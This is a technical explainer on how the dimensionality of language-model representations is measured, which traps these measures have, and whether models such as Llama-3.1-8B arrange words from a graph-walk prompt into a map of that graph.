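# Low-dimensional geometry of in-context representations in language models, and how it depends on architecture

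## What does it mean to say that a model's representations are low-dimensional?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers and revises that list many times. Researchers call the list a representation or an activation vector, and treat it as a point in a space with one axis per number, usually hundreds or thousands of axes. A collection of such points may spread out in every direction or lie close to a line, a plane or a curved sheet. The collection is low-dimensional when the points differ mostly along a few directions, and many papers then describe it as "collapsed".

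The few directions are sometimes interpretable. Under some prompts, the vectors for a set of words take on the same arrangement as the graph that generated the prompt. Under others, a vector's position along one axis correlates with the model's uncertainty about the next word. The claim that a model's representations are low-dimensional is incomplete unless it includes the kind of vector, the prompts, and the method of counting dimensions, because papers that differ in these choices can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

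### From text to vectors

A prompt enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in an embedding table, and each layer then adds its output to these vectors. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers.

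In a transformer, the most common design, a layer has two parts. A feed-forward network works on each position separately, and attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the (normalised) residual vector at position $i$ by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all positions up to $i$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

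$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of each key vector. The keys determine which positions a head attends to, and the values are the content it retrieves from them. A layer runs many heads in parallel, and an output matrix maps their results into the residual stream.

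A state-space model such as Mamba uses a fixed-size state instead of attention. It updates this state at each token, so whatever it keeps of the earlier text has to fit into the state. Its layers, like a transformer's, add their outputs to a residual stream, so the two architectures can be compared.

In in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern or task from its prompt alone, without any change to its weights. Any trace of that learning must be in the activations, so researchers study their geometry.

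### Counting directions

Most of the measures start from principal component analysis (PCA). Take $N$ vectors with $D$ coordinates each, subtract their mean, and look for the direction along which the points vary most. That direction is the first principal component, PC1. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, describe PC2 as the direction perpendicular to it that captures the most of what variance remains, and so on down. In matrix terms the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ The explained variance of the first $k$ components is their share of the total,

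$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

A share requires a choice of $k$. The participation ratio avoids the choice by turning the whole list of variances into one number:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $m$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR equals $m$. If a cloud has variances 8, 1 and 1 along three directions, PC1 holds 80% of the variance and PR is $10^2/(64+1+1)=100/66$, or about 1.5. By this measure, the cloud has between one and two dimensions, even though it varies along three.

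Effective rank is a gentler count. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, took it over from earlier work by Roy and Vetterli as a way to judge image models without labelled data. It uses the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the data matrix, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances:

$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

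For the variances 8, 1 and 1, RankMe is about 2.6, compared with 1.5 for PR, and the gap can be much larger. If we keep the 8 but divide the remaining 2 units evenly among a hundred directions, PC1 still holds 80% of the variance and PR is still only about 1.6, because squaring the variances makes the small ones negligible in the sum. RankMe rises to about 73, because it uses square roots, which give small variances more relative weight. Two papers can therefore report very different "dimensions" for the same data if it has a long tail of weak directions. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of a single method, but their concern is with inferring a model's quality from its rank. Their advice doesn't rule out using RankMe to describe how two architectures spread their vectors.

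Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, wanted a score that runs from 0 for a line to 1 for a ball. Their recipe rotates the data onto its principal components, rescales the list of variances to a fixed length, measures its distance from a list of ones, and converts the distance into a fraction of dimensions used. The algebra simplifies to

$$\mathrm{IsoScore}=\frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{D-1},$$

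so IsoScore is the participation ratio on a different scale and cannot serve as independent confirmation of it. A flat disk in three dimensions scores 0.5. The cloud with variances 8, 1 and 1 scores 0.26 in a three-dimensional space and about 0.0001 if the same cloud sits in a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates.

All of these count straight directions. A nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension counts how many ways there are to move locally, even if the sheet on which the points lie is bent. The standard version is TwoNN, from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, find the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest, and take the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$. If the points are locally uniform on an $m$-dimensional surface, the chance of a ratio no larger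 than $\mu$ is

$$F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=-\frac{\log(1-F(\mu))}{\log\mu}.$$

The median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.007 in a hundred dimensions, where nearly all neighbours are about equally far away. Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, discard the largest tenth, plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ and fit a line through the origin, whose slope estimates $m$. The estimate was 2.01 for 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet in three-dimensional space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, applied the method layer by layer to models that send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. The dimension rose through the shallow layers, peaked in the middle-to-deep ones and declined towards the output, so a single figure for a model also depends on which layer is measured.

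Dirichlet energy does not count directions at all. It measures whether the vectors respect a given graph. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, compute it from one vector $h_i$ per graph node:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means that neighbours lie close together. It also reaches zero if all the vectors are identical, and halving the length of every vector cuts it to a quarter, so a falling energy need not mean a better map. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with standardised vectors to exclude the trivial solution, and found qualitatively similar but noisier curves. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) pairs the energy with distance correlation, which rises as the arrangement comes to match the graph. A correlation does not improve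 merely because everything shrinks.

### Three clouds of points

The word "collapse" has become attached to at least three collections of vectors that have little in common.

Park and colleagues analyze representations within a single prompt, which is a random walk over a graph whose nodes are labeled with ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird". At a chosen point in the prompt, they take the residual-stream vectors of the last 50 tokens at one layer and average them for each word. For a four-by-four grid, they run PCA on the resulting 16 averages.

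Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, ran PCA on one vector from each of 75 prompts, partly to see whether PC1 orders the prompts by predictive entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token). They generated 1,000 candidate prompts from encyclopedia articles, news, fiction, code and question-answering text, sorted them into five bands by entropy, and sampled 15 from each band. To make each prompt's vector, they concatenated the final token's last-layer value vectors from all heads. They standardised every coordinate before running PCA.

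*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) studies the representations of tokens in ordinary text. It takes about 500,000 residual-stream vectors per layer from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and measures their geometry with RankMe, IsoScore and the PC1 share. The claim that a single direction dominates transformer representations refers to this setting.

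| Cloud | One point is | Number of points | What makes the points differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word means (Park and colleagues) | the average residual vector of one word in a stretch of one prompt | 16 for a four-by-four grid | which word it is |
| Prompt vectors (Agarwal and colleagues) | the last-layer value vectors of a prompt's final token | 75 | which prompt it is |
| Corpus tokens (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) | the residual vector of one token | about 500,000 | word, position, topic and everything else |

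A toy model shows how much measured dimensionality can depend on whether we analyze individual token vectors or word averages. Each token vector is the sum of two parts. One part depends only on the token's position in the text and lies along a single direction, with variance 90. The other depends only on which word the token is, and has variance 1 along each of ten further directions. Over a corpus, PC1 holds 90% of the variance and PR is about 1.2, so the token vectors lie nearly along a line. Averaging each word's vectors over many positions makes the positional part the same for every word, and subtracting the mean then removes it. The remaining variance is spread equally over ten directions, which gives a PR of 10.

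Conversely, sixteen word means could form a perfect flat grid inside a model whose token vectors spread evenly across thousands of directions, because 16 points out of half a million barely change the overall variances. Prompt vectors are a further step removed because they are value vectors, which are residual vectors multiplied by a learned matrix. That matrix can remove the residual stream's strongest direction or amplify a weak one. So evidence that attention flattens the corpus cloud does not let us predict anything about graph maps, and a one-dimensional cloud of value vectors is compatible with a residual stream of any shape.

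### Traps in the measurements

Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane. In general $N$ points, once centred, span at most $N-1$ dimensions. Sixteen word means therefore span at most 15 and 75 prompts at most 74, whatever the model does and however wide its vectors are. The limit bites well before it is reached. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate law for the participation ratio that one measures from $P$ points with $Q$ coordinates when the true value is $\gamma$:

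$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma .$$

With thousands of coordinates, the middle term hardly matters. At 75 points, a cloud with a true dimension of 50 has a measured dimension of about 30, and one with a true dimension of 500 has a measured dimension of about 65, so a tenfold difference shrinks to about twofold. The law assumes vectors of similar length and fairly large numbers, so it is only a rough guide for 16 points. Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the formula that use the same point or coordinate twice, and correct it by averaging only over distinct ones.

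Noise has the opposite effect. In a 50-token window over 16 words, each word appears about three times on average, so its mean still varies a good deal with the particular contexts it appeared in. If that variation points in all directions, it adds a little variance to each one and raises the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that context moves a better model's vectors more, so the inflation is largest just where a researcher may want to claim a difference. To correct for this, it splits the contexts into two disjoint halves, computes the means separately, and uses only the variation that the halves share.

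A sequence of vectors can also look low-dimensional because it changes smoothly. Vectors from successive tokens, or from a prompt that grows one example at a time, are not independent draws, since each shares most of its context with the one before. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes PCA on a random walk in a very high-dimensional space, where each step is independent and has no preferred direction. The $k$-th component's share of the variance tends to $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, so PC1 explains about 61%, the first two components together explain about 76%, and the participation ratio is exactly 2.5. The walk traces smooth cosine curves when plotted on its leading components.

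Representations can also look low-dimensional because a few coordinates or tokens have very large values. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that often just one to three coordinates dominate the usual similarity measures in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that these coordinates are not the ones that matter most for the models' behaviour. A single token can have a similar effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe "massive activations", extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, analysed the matrix of all token vectors in a prompt. They proved that if $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, the largest squared singular value is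 at least $M$, while all the squared singular values sum to $M+R$. If the first vector is a thousand times as long as each of 999 others, a ratio within the range they observed, one direction accounts for at least 99.9% of that sum, even though the other 999 vectors may point anywhere. When they removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, an entropy measure of spread stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

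This is strong evidence that one token can make the whole prompt look compressed. Two of the three clouds, the late window of word means and the final tokens from prompts of any length, leave out the first token. The third, a corpus sample, may include first tokens, and its PC1 share can depend on whether it does.

Measured dimension also depends on whether the mean is subtracted first. RankMe and the singular values above can be computed without centring, but if the points lie far from the origin, one large direction then reflects only their offset. Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of the mean vector in GPT-2 range from about −32 to 198. Subtracting such a mean drastically changes average cosine similarity, a popular measure behind the claim that embeddings occupy a narrow cone.

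Standardising gives every coordinate a variance of one before PCA, which stops high-variance coordinates from dominating but also changes what PCA measures. Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1 have a PC1 share of 99% before standardising and 50% after. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, shows with three variables that doubling one changes the principal components of the raw data but not those of the standardised data. Standardising also gives low-variance coordinates as much weight as high-variance ones, so if a signal occupies ten coordinates and faint noise the other thousand, noise supplies about 99% of the standardised variance. Park and colleagues run PCA on the word means directly and Agarwal and colleagues on standardised values, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A more basic problem with value vectors is that multiplying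 a head's values by an invertible matrix, and its output weights by the inverse, can change the variance shares without changing any of the model's predictions.

Measures of intrinsic dimension and linear measures such as PCA give different results when points lie along a curve. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle specifies each point, but PCA needs two components of equal size, so the PC1 share is 50%. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a similar case in a language model, which keeps a count of characters so that it can break lines of text at the right place. The count runs along a rippled one-dimensional curve in a subspace of several dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible counts. Whether to call this representation one-dimensional depends on whether we want to know how many variables it encodes or how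 many linear dimensions it occupies.

Nearest-neighbour estimates also have weaknesses. When Facco and colleagues added faint noise in 20 directions to a flat sheet, the estimate was 2 with around 1,000 points, but it rose with more points because neighbours were then close enough together for the noise to matter. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found a worse failure in embedding tables. A few hundred unusually short vectors sit near the origin and become the two nearest neighbours of thousands of other tokens, at almost equal distances, so the ratio $r_2/r_1$ is near 1 and the estimated dimension is enormous. With a five-neighbour estimator related to TwoNN, the estimated dimension of the Pythia models' tables rose from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors, or scaling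 all vectors to equal length, gave estimates of 10 to 17 at every model size, which showed that the growth was an artefact.

### What a null baseline can rule out

A null baseline is the value a measure takes when the structure of interest is absent. Each kind of baseline removes some structure and keeps the rest, so it guards against only some of these traps.

Independent Gaussian vectors address the shortage of points, provided their number matches the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues give the expected PC1 share of random vectors as $1/d$ for $d$ coordinates, "typically" about 5%. But the joined value vectors of Pythia-410M have 1,024 coordinates, for which $1/d$ is 0.1%, and the formula leaves out the number of prompts. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, sets out for random matrices,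 leads to a share of roughly

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\right)^2 .$$

For 75 prompts and 1,024 coordinates, this expression gives about 2%, so 5% is a safe threshold here even though its derivation is invalid. For 16 word means in 4,096 coordinates, it gives about 7%. Real activations easily exceed these percentages, but this shows only that the vectors are not independent, evenly spread noise. A plain random walk exceeds them too, and it is the fairer null model when the points form a sequence.

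One form of shuffling permutes each coordinate separately across the points, which keeps every coordinate's size but breaks the links between coordinates. If the PC1 share stays high, a few large coordinates are enough to explain it. Another form permutes the labels, so that "apple" receives the vector of "bird". This leaves the cloud of points unchanged, so it cannot change the participation ratio. It tests alignment by checking whether the energy on the true graph is lower than on random assignments of the same vectors. That comparison also avoids the shrinking problem, since both energies shrink together. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) shuffles category labels in this way, which should reduce its index of convergence within categories to about zero. It also shuffles the order of the layers to check measures of the path from layer to layer.

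An untrained model with random weights shows which patterns the architecture and prompts produce without training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a diamond lattice that appears in plots of all coordinates of the hidden states across layers. Randomly initialised models for language, vision and audio also produced the lattice, and training only skewed it. The conclusion can also depend on whether the baseline is an untrained model or Gaussian random vectors. For the average overlap between columns of the key matrices, Agarwal and colleagues report 0.35 to 0.45 at initialisation, 0.034 to 0.18 in most layers after training, and 0.02 to 0.04 for random vectors of the same length. Training made the columns more nearly perpendicular than they were at initialisation, but in most cases less so than random vectors.

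However, comparing a trained model with an untrained one does not show whether massive activations cause the apparent compression. In the Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed through training, the first token's oversized activations and the apparent compression emerged together at around step 1,000, so both would look like effects of learning in a comparison with step 0. The direct check is to drop the first token and measure again. There is no null baseline for the effects of curvature or standardisation either. For a curved cloud, the remedy is to report an intrinsic dimension alongside the PCA figures. For standardisation, it is to run the analysis with and without it.

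## Do words in a prompt become arranged like the graph that generated it?

Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that when Llama-3.1-8B reads a long string of words generated by a walk over a graph, its average representations of the words can form a map of that graph, even though the prompt contains only the words. For example, the averages come to lie roughly in a grid or a ring, depending on which shape the walk followed. Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in several models, but they disagree about what the map contributes to the models' predictions.

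### The graph-tracing task

For the grid, Park and colleagues assign 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "opera", at random to the cells of a four-by-four square. Words in horizontally or vertically adjacent cells are neighbours. A walk starts on one word and moves to a random neighbour at each step, and the prompt lists the words it visits, up to 1,400 of them. Consecutive words are always neighbours, and nothing else in the prompt indicates where a word belongs, not even its ordinary meaning, because the placement is random.

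A second graph is a honeycomb of 30 words. The third is a ring of ten fruits and vegetables. Its prompt lists randomly chosen pairs of neighbours, such as "apple" with "banana" or "fig" with "carrot", instead of a walk. In each case the model has to predict a neighbour of the last word.

The map plots the word means on their first two principal components. To ensure that every word appears in the 50-token window, Park and colleagues run one prompt starting from each word. If they pool the whole batch, each mean for the grid averages about 50 occurrences instead of three and is much less noisy.

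### A map that forms in the deeper layers

In the vectors after layer 26 of 32, the grid becomes clearer as the context grows from 200 to 400 to 1,400 tokens. On the ring, "apple" and "orange" are four steps apart, out of a maximum of five. At layer 6 their vectors are close together, as one would expect of two fruits. By layer 26 they are on nearly opposite sides, more clearly after 400 tokens than after 100. The arrangement thus depends more on ordinary meaning in the early layers and more on the prompt in the later ones.

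The grid's spacing is wide in the centre and narrow at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often each word occurs. In the long run, a random walk visits a cell in proportion to its number of neighbours, so each of the four central words appears twice as often as a corner word. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) derives a similar distortion from a theory in which attention repeatedly averages over neighbours.

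A plot can make a match look closer than it is, so Park and colleagues also compared the two components with the coordinates that graph theory gives for a low-energy drawing of each graph. The absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 for the ring, and about 0.75 for the honeycomb. The ring values come from layer 10, an earlier layer where the ring was visible, and the others come from the last layer.

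The plane in which such a map appears depends on which words are neighbours. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, repeated the grid experiment ten times with the same words in the same cells, and the two leading components spanned similar planes each time. The planes were barely aligned when the same words moved to different cells, and almost unrelated when the words changed as well. This is what one would expect if the model builds the map from the words' own vectors.

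The number of directions depends on the graph too. One of Ransome's other graphs looked like a three-dimensional shape projected onto a plane. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) allowed two directions for flat grids but four for a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up.

All the models in which researchers have reported these maps so far are transformers:

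| Source | Models | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and 9B | grid, ring, honeycomb |
| *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* | Gemma-3 4B, 12B and 27B, OLMo-2-13B | square grids and lines of 16 or 25 words |
| Matsutani and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B | three rectangular grids, a triangular grid, a torus |

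The results vary across models and graphs. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring appeared in the second and third components instead of the first two. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* corrects the energy for shrinkage by dividing it by the total squared distance between all pairs of words. The paper confirms the general pattern, but for some combinations of model and graph, the arrangement formed early and then deteriorated as the prompt grew.

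The evidence for Qwen3 is also of a different kind, because it comes from a linear probe, which Matsutani and colleagues trained to find the few directions in which distance best predicts whether two words are neighbours. The probe performed at chance on random vectors and far better on the model's. But a trained probe can pick out directions that carry very little variance, so its success shows only that the graph is recoverable, whereas the PCA plots show that the graph can account for the largest differences between word means.

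### How the predictions improve

Park and colleagues score a prediction by adding up the probability that the model gives to all valid neighbours. If the walk has reached word $w_t$, and $\mathcal N(w_t)$ is the set of its neighbours, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_t=\sum_{w\in\mathcal N(w_t)}p(w\mid w_1,\dots,w_t).$$

If "car" has the neighbours "apple" and "bird", the score at "car" is the probability of "apple" plus that of "bird". A model that spread its probability evenly over the words of the graph would score about 0.2 on the 16-word grid and exactly 0.2 on the ten-word ring, so the first part of any rise in the score may reflect only that the model has learned which words are in the graph. A high score also doesn't require knowledge of the whole graph, since a model that puts all its probability on one valid neighbour scores 1. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry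 of Language Models* (2026), which uses a grid task with Gemma-2-27B, avoids the first problem by checking whether neighbours get higher scores than the other words in the graph.

Llama's accuracy on the grid rises with context. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the experiment and found that accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

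Park and colleagues most emphasize that, in every model and on every graph, Dirichlet energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They infer that the model can make valid predictions only after it learns the structure.

The order is suggestive, but the energy minimum and the visible map may be different events. Park and colleagues' fitted curve for the 16-word grid puts the start of the fast rise at about 26 tokens, but the plots show a clear grid only after hundreds of tokens, so low energy at that early stage cannot reflect a finished map. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) also found that energy need not fall as the map becomes clearer. When Llama-3.1-8B was given walks on a 16-word ring, the ring was only partly visible after 200 tokens and clear after 1,400, yet the normalised energy, if anything, rose from 0.785 at short context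 to 0.828, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

Their normalisation also hints at how flat the cloud is. A perfectly even ring in a plane would score about 0.08, and unrelated vectors would score about 1.07. A score of 0.828 means that at least 39% of the variation between the word means is something other than an even ring, so the vectors did not lie in a plane, even though the ring in the plot was real.

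### Memorisation and the sudden rise

Accuracy could also rise through simple recall. If the current word has appeared earlier in a walk, then the word that followed it is a valid answer. Park and colleagues call this the memorisation solution and work out how fast it would improve. They assume that the model scores 1 if it has seen the current word before and 0 if it hasn't. With $n$ words in the graph and $l$ random draws so far, the expected accuracy is

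$$p_1=1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

A stricter version requires two earlier appearances:

$$p_2=p_1-\frac{l}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l-1}.$$

Park and colleagues compared both curves with Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25, and neither fitted. Llama's accuracy improved very slowly at first and then, from a fairly definite point, much faster. On the 16-word grid, $p_1$ is already 0.81 after 26 draws, about where Llama's fast phase is only beginning. On honeycombs, Llama's accuracy was generally below both curves.

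This rules out perfect recall after seeing a pair once or twice, but not copying in general, because a model whose confidence in a remembered pair grows with each repetition would also lag behind both curves. The formula also treats the words as independent draws, whereas a walk often returns to nodes it has already visited and so covers the graph more slowly.

A model could even give a valid answer without any memory of earlier visits. The word just before the current one is always a neighbour, so a model that repeated that earlier word would score 1 from the second word onwards. Missing information alone therefore cannot explain Llama's low accuracy at the start. Part of the slow phase must be the time the model takes to settle on any rule that fits this kind of text.

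Park and colleagues propose a different reason for the sudden change of pace. They compare it to percolation, a process studied in physics in which links appear at random between isolated points. At first there are only small clusters, but beyond a critical number of links one large cluster connects much of the graph. To locate the transition, they fitted two straight lines to accuracy against the logarithm of context length and took the point where the lines meet. This was at a context length of about 26 for the 16-word grid and 13 for the ten-word ring, and it increased as a power law in the number of words.

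The comparison is attractive because the energy on a disconnected graph is zero when all the words in each cluster share a vector. Those vectors contain no information about the arrangement inside a cluster, so the leading components show only which cluster a word belongs to. A map can appear only once the clusters have joined.

Park and colleagues call the analogy with percolation loose and note that a proper test would need a much wider range of graph sizes. A more specific difficulty is that the links a single walk has traversed are always connected, so a walk on a grid never produces the separate clusters that percolation starts from. The pairs in the ring prompts do produce them, but a long ring stays in pieces until nearly every link has appeared, so it has no critical point partway. The percolation account could still hold if the model registers a link only after several repetitions,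 because the registered links could then be disconnected even when the traversed ones are not. The power law doesn't settle whether the account is right, because a model that copies would also need more context on a larger graph, where a walk takes longer to return to any given word.

### When the prompt contradicts what the words mean

Most of these words are not strongly related to one another, so the model has few existing associations that could interfere with the prompt's graph. But language models already arrange the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring, in which no day was next to its usual neighbours, and gave Llama random pairs of days that were adjacent in the new ring.

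After layer 21, the first two components still showed the ordinary week as a ring, and the links from the prompt formed a star when drawn on them. In the third and fourth components, those links formed the new ring.

The picture alone does not show that the prompt created the new ring. Suppose the shuffled order were Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. Placing each day at twice its usual angle around the circle gives the same ring. A weekday circle that bends slightly out of its plane can have a component with this arrangement, so for some shuffles the new ring could be visible without any prompt. The change with context is better evidence, because the energy with respect to the new ring fell along the third and fourth components as the prompt grew, and a fixed bend in the old circle would not explain that.

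The predictions changed as well. At first Llama continued the pairs in calendar order, but that tendency dropped quickly, and with more examples the model came to follow the new order. The old ring still accounted for more of the variance at that point, so the variance a component explains is a poor guide to how much it matters for predicting the next word.

In the weekday experiment, the prompt adds a structure and the old one remains, so "collapse" does not describe these results. For example, if the ordinary circle has a variance of 1 along each of two directions, its participation ratio is 2. If the prompt adds a ring with a variance of 0.5 along each of two further directions, the ratio rises to 3.6, because the words' mean representations now vary along four directions instead of two.

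Two prompt structures can coexist in the same way. Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed equal parts of grid-walk and ring-walk segments over the same 16 words. After 1,400 tokens, both graphs were recoverable, each in its own set of components, and the two sets were perpendicular to each other.

The case that the grid replaces the words' original meanings is stronger for unrelated words, since the grid then appears in the first two principal components. Park and colleagues describe this as a sudden reorganisation, and Yang and colleagues try to explain why context can suppress a word's original meaning. But the main analysis by Yang and colleagues uses a simplified transformer without residual connections, which in a real model carry each word's starting vector forward through every layer. A plot of two components also looks the same whether they hold 90% of the variance or 30%. A grid in the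 plot therefore does not show that the old differences between the words have disappeared, or that the words' mean vectors as a whole have become two-dimensional.

### Does the model use the map?

Park and colleagues propose that the model infers the graph from the prompt by a process similar to minimising energy, and that the resulting map lets it predict valid next words. They note a parallel with people. After people watch random walks over a graph of pictures, brain scans show a structured representation of that graph in the hippocampal–entorhinal region.

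A plot of activations cannot establish this claim about function, so Park and colleagues also ran a preliminary intervention. They took the vector of the last word in the prompt and changed only its first two or three components, to match the mean of another word in the graph, the target. They then measured how much probability the model gave to the target's neighbours. They did this for 1,000 prompts per graph and every possible target.

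| Change to the last word's vector | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Random vector | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| First two components | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| First three components | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The effect is large, while a random change has almost no effect. Park and colleagues conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions. Even this partial role has two possible explanations. The model may use the fact that "bird" lies between its neighbours. Alternatively, because each word has its own place in the plot, moving a vector to the place of "bird" also makes it more like the vector for "bird" in general, and the model may then continue from "bird" as it would from any repeated word.

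Ransome instead deleted a three-dimensional subspace from the model's vectors. This subspace captured 93.3% of the variation among the map directions from the ten repeated runs. Deleting it cut the average probability on valid neighbours from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace gave 89.7%. The model therefore depends on something in those directions, but it still does far better than chance without them. Like the substitution, the deletion disturbs the identity of the words as well as their arrangement.

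Contrary to Park and colleagues, Arditi concludes that attention heads solve the task by copying earlier word pairs, and that the map is a by-product of this copying. Under both accounts, accuracy should rise with context and the mean representations of the words should come to resemble the graph, so telling the accounts apart requires intervening on the heads.

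## Why would mixing neighbouring words produce a map of the graph?

In a random walk, the word before the current one is always its neighbour in the graph. A mechanism that adds some of the previous word's vector to the current word's vector therefore mixes neighbours. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi proposes that this mixing produces the map, and illustrates this with a toy calculation that involves no language model.

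Arditi gives each of the 16 grid cells a random vector $e_i$ with 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3.1-8B. PCA on these vectors shows a shapeless cloud. Arditi then adds to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}e_j .$$

After a single round of this, PCA shows a clear four-by-four grid.

The mixed vectors approximate each word's mean representation across its occurrences. A single occurrence of "bird" includes information from only the word before it. Over many occurrences, each neighbour of "bird" precedes it about equally often, so the mean is roughly the vector for "bird" plus the average of its neighbours' vectors.

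### Averaging keeps the smooth patterns

Measuring how far each node's vector extends along any one direction in the vector space gives a pattern on the graph, with one number per node. Some patterns change slowly from node to node, while others flip sign at every step. Adding the neighbours' average to each node's value nearly doubles a slowly changing pattern, because the average is close to the node's own value, but it cancels a pattern that flips at every step.

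A ring of ten nodes makes this exact. Number the nodes $i=0,\dots,9$. Every pattern on the ring is a sum of waves $\cos(2\pi ki/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi ki/10)$, where $k$ is the number of full cycles around the ring. With $\theta=2\pi k/10$, a standard identity gives

$$\tfrac12\big[\cos\theta(i-1)+\cos\theta(i+1)\big]=\cos\theta\,\cos\theta i ,$$

and the same holds for sines. Averaging over neighbours thus returns the same wave multiplied by $\cos(2\pi k/10)$. Adding this to the original multiplies the wave's variance by

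$$\big(1+\cos(2\pi k/10)\big)^2 .$$

The constant wave, $k=0$, disappears when PCA subtracts the mean. This leaves nine waves, a cosine and a sine for each $k$ from 1 to 4 and the alternating wave at $k=5$. Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so each wave starts with about a ninth of the variance.

| Cycles around the ring | Variance multiplied by | Share before mixing | After one round | After two rounds |
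|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two waves) | 3.27 | 22% | 60% | 77% |
| 2 (two waves) | 1.71 | 22% | 31% | 21% |
| 3 (two waves) | 0.48 | 22% | 9% | 2% |
| 4 (two waves) | 0.04 | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 (one wave) | 0 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The two waves with $k=1$ assign node $i$ the coordinates $(\cos 2\pi i/10,\ \sin 2\pi i/10)$, which are ten evenly spaced points on a circle. This circle is the map of the graph, and mixing makes the two waves the first two principal components. The cloud is less flat than it looks in a plot of those components, because its participation ratio only falls from 9 to 4.4 after one round of mixing and to 3.1 after two.

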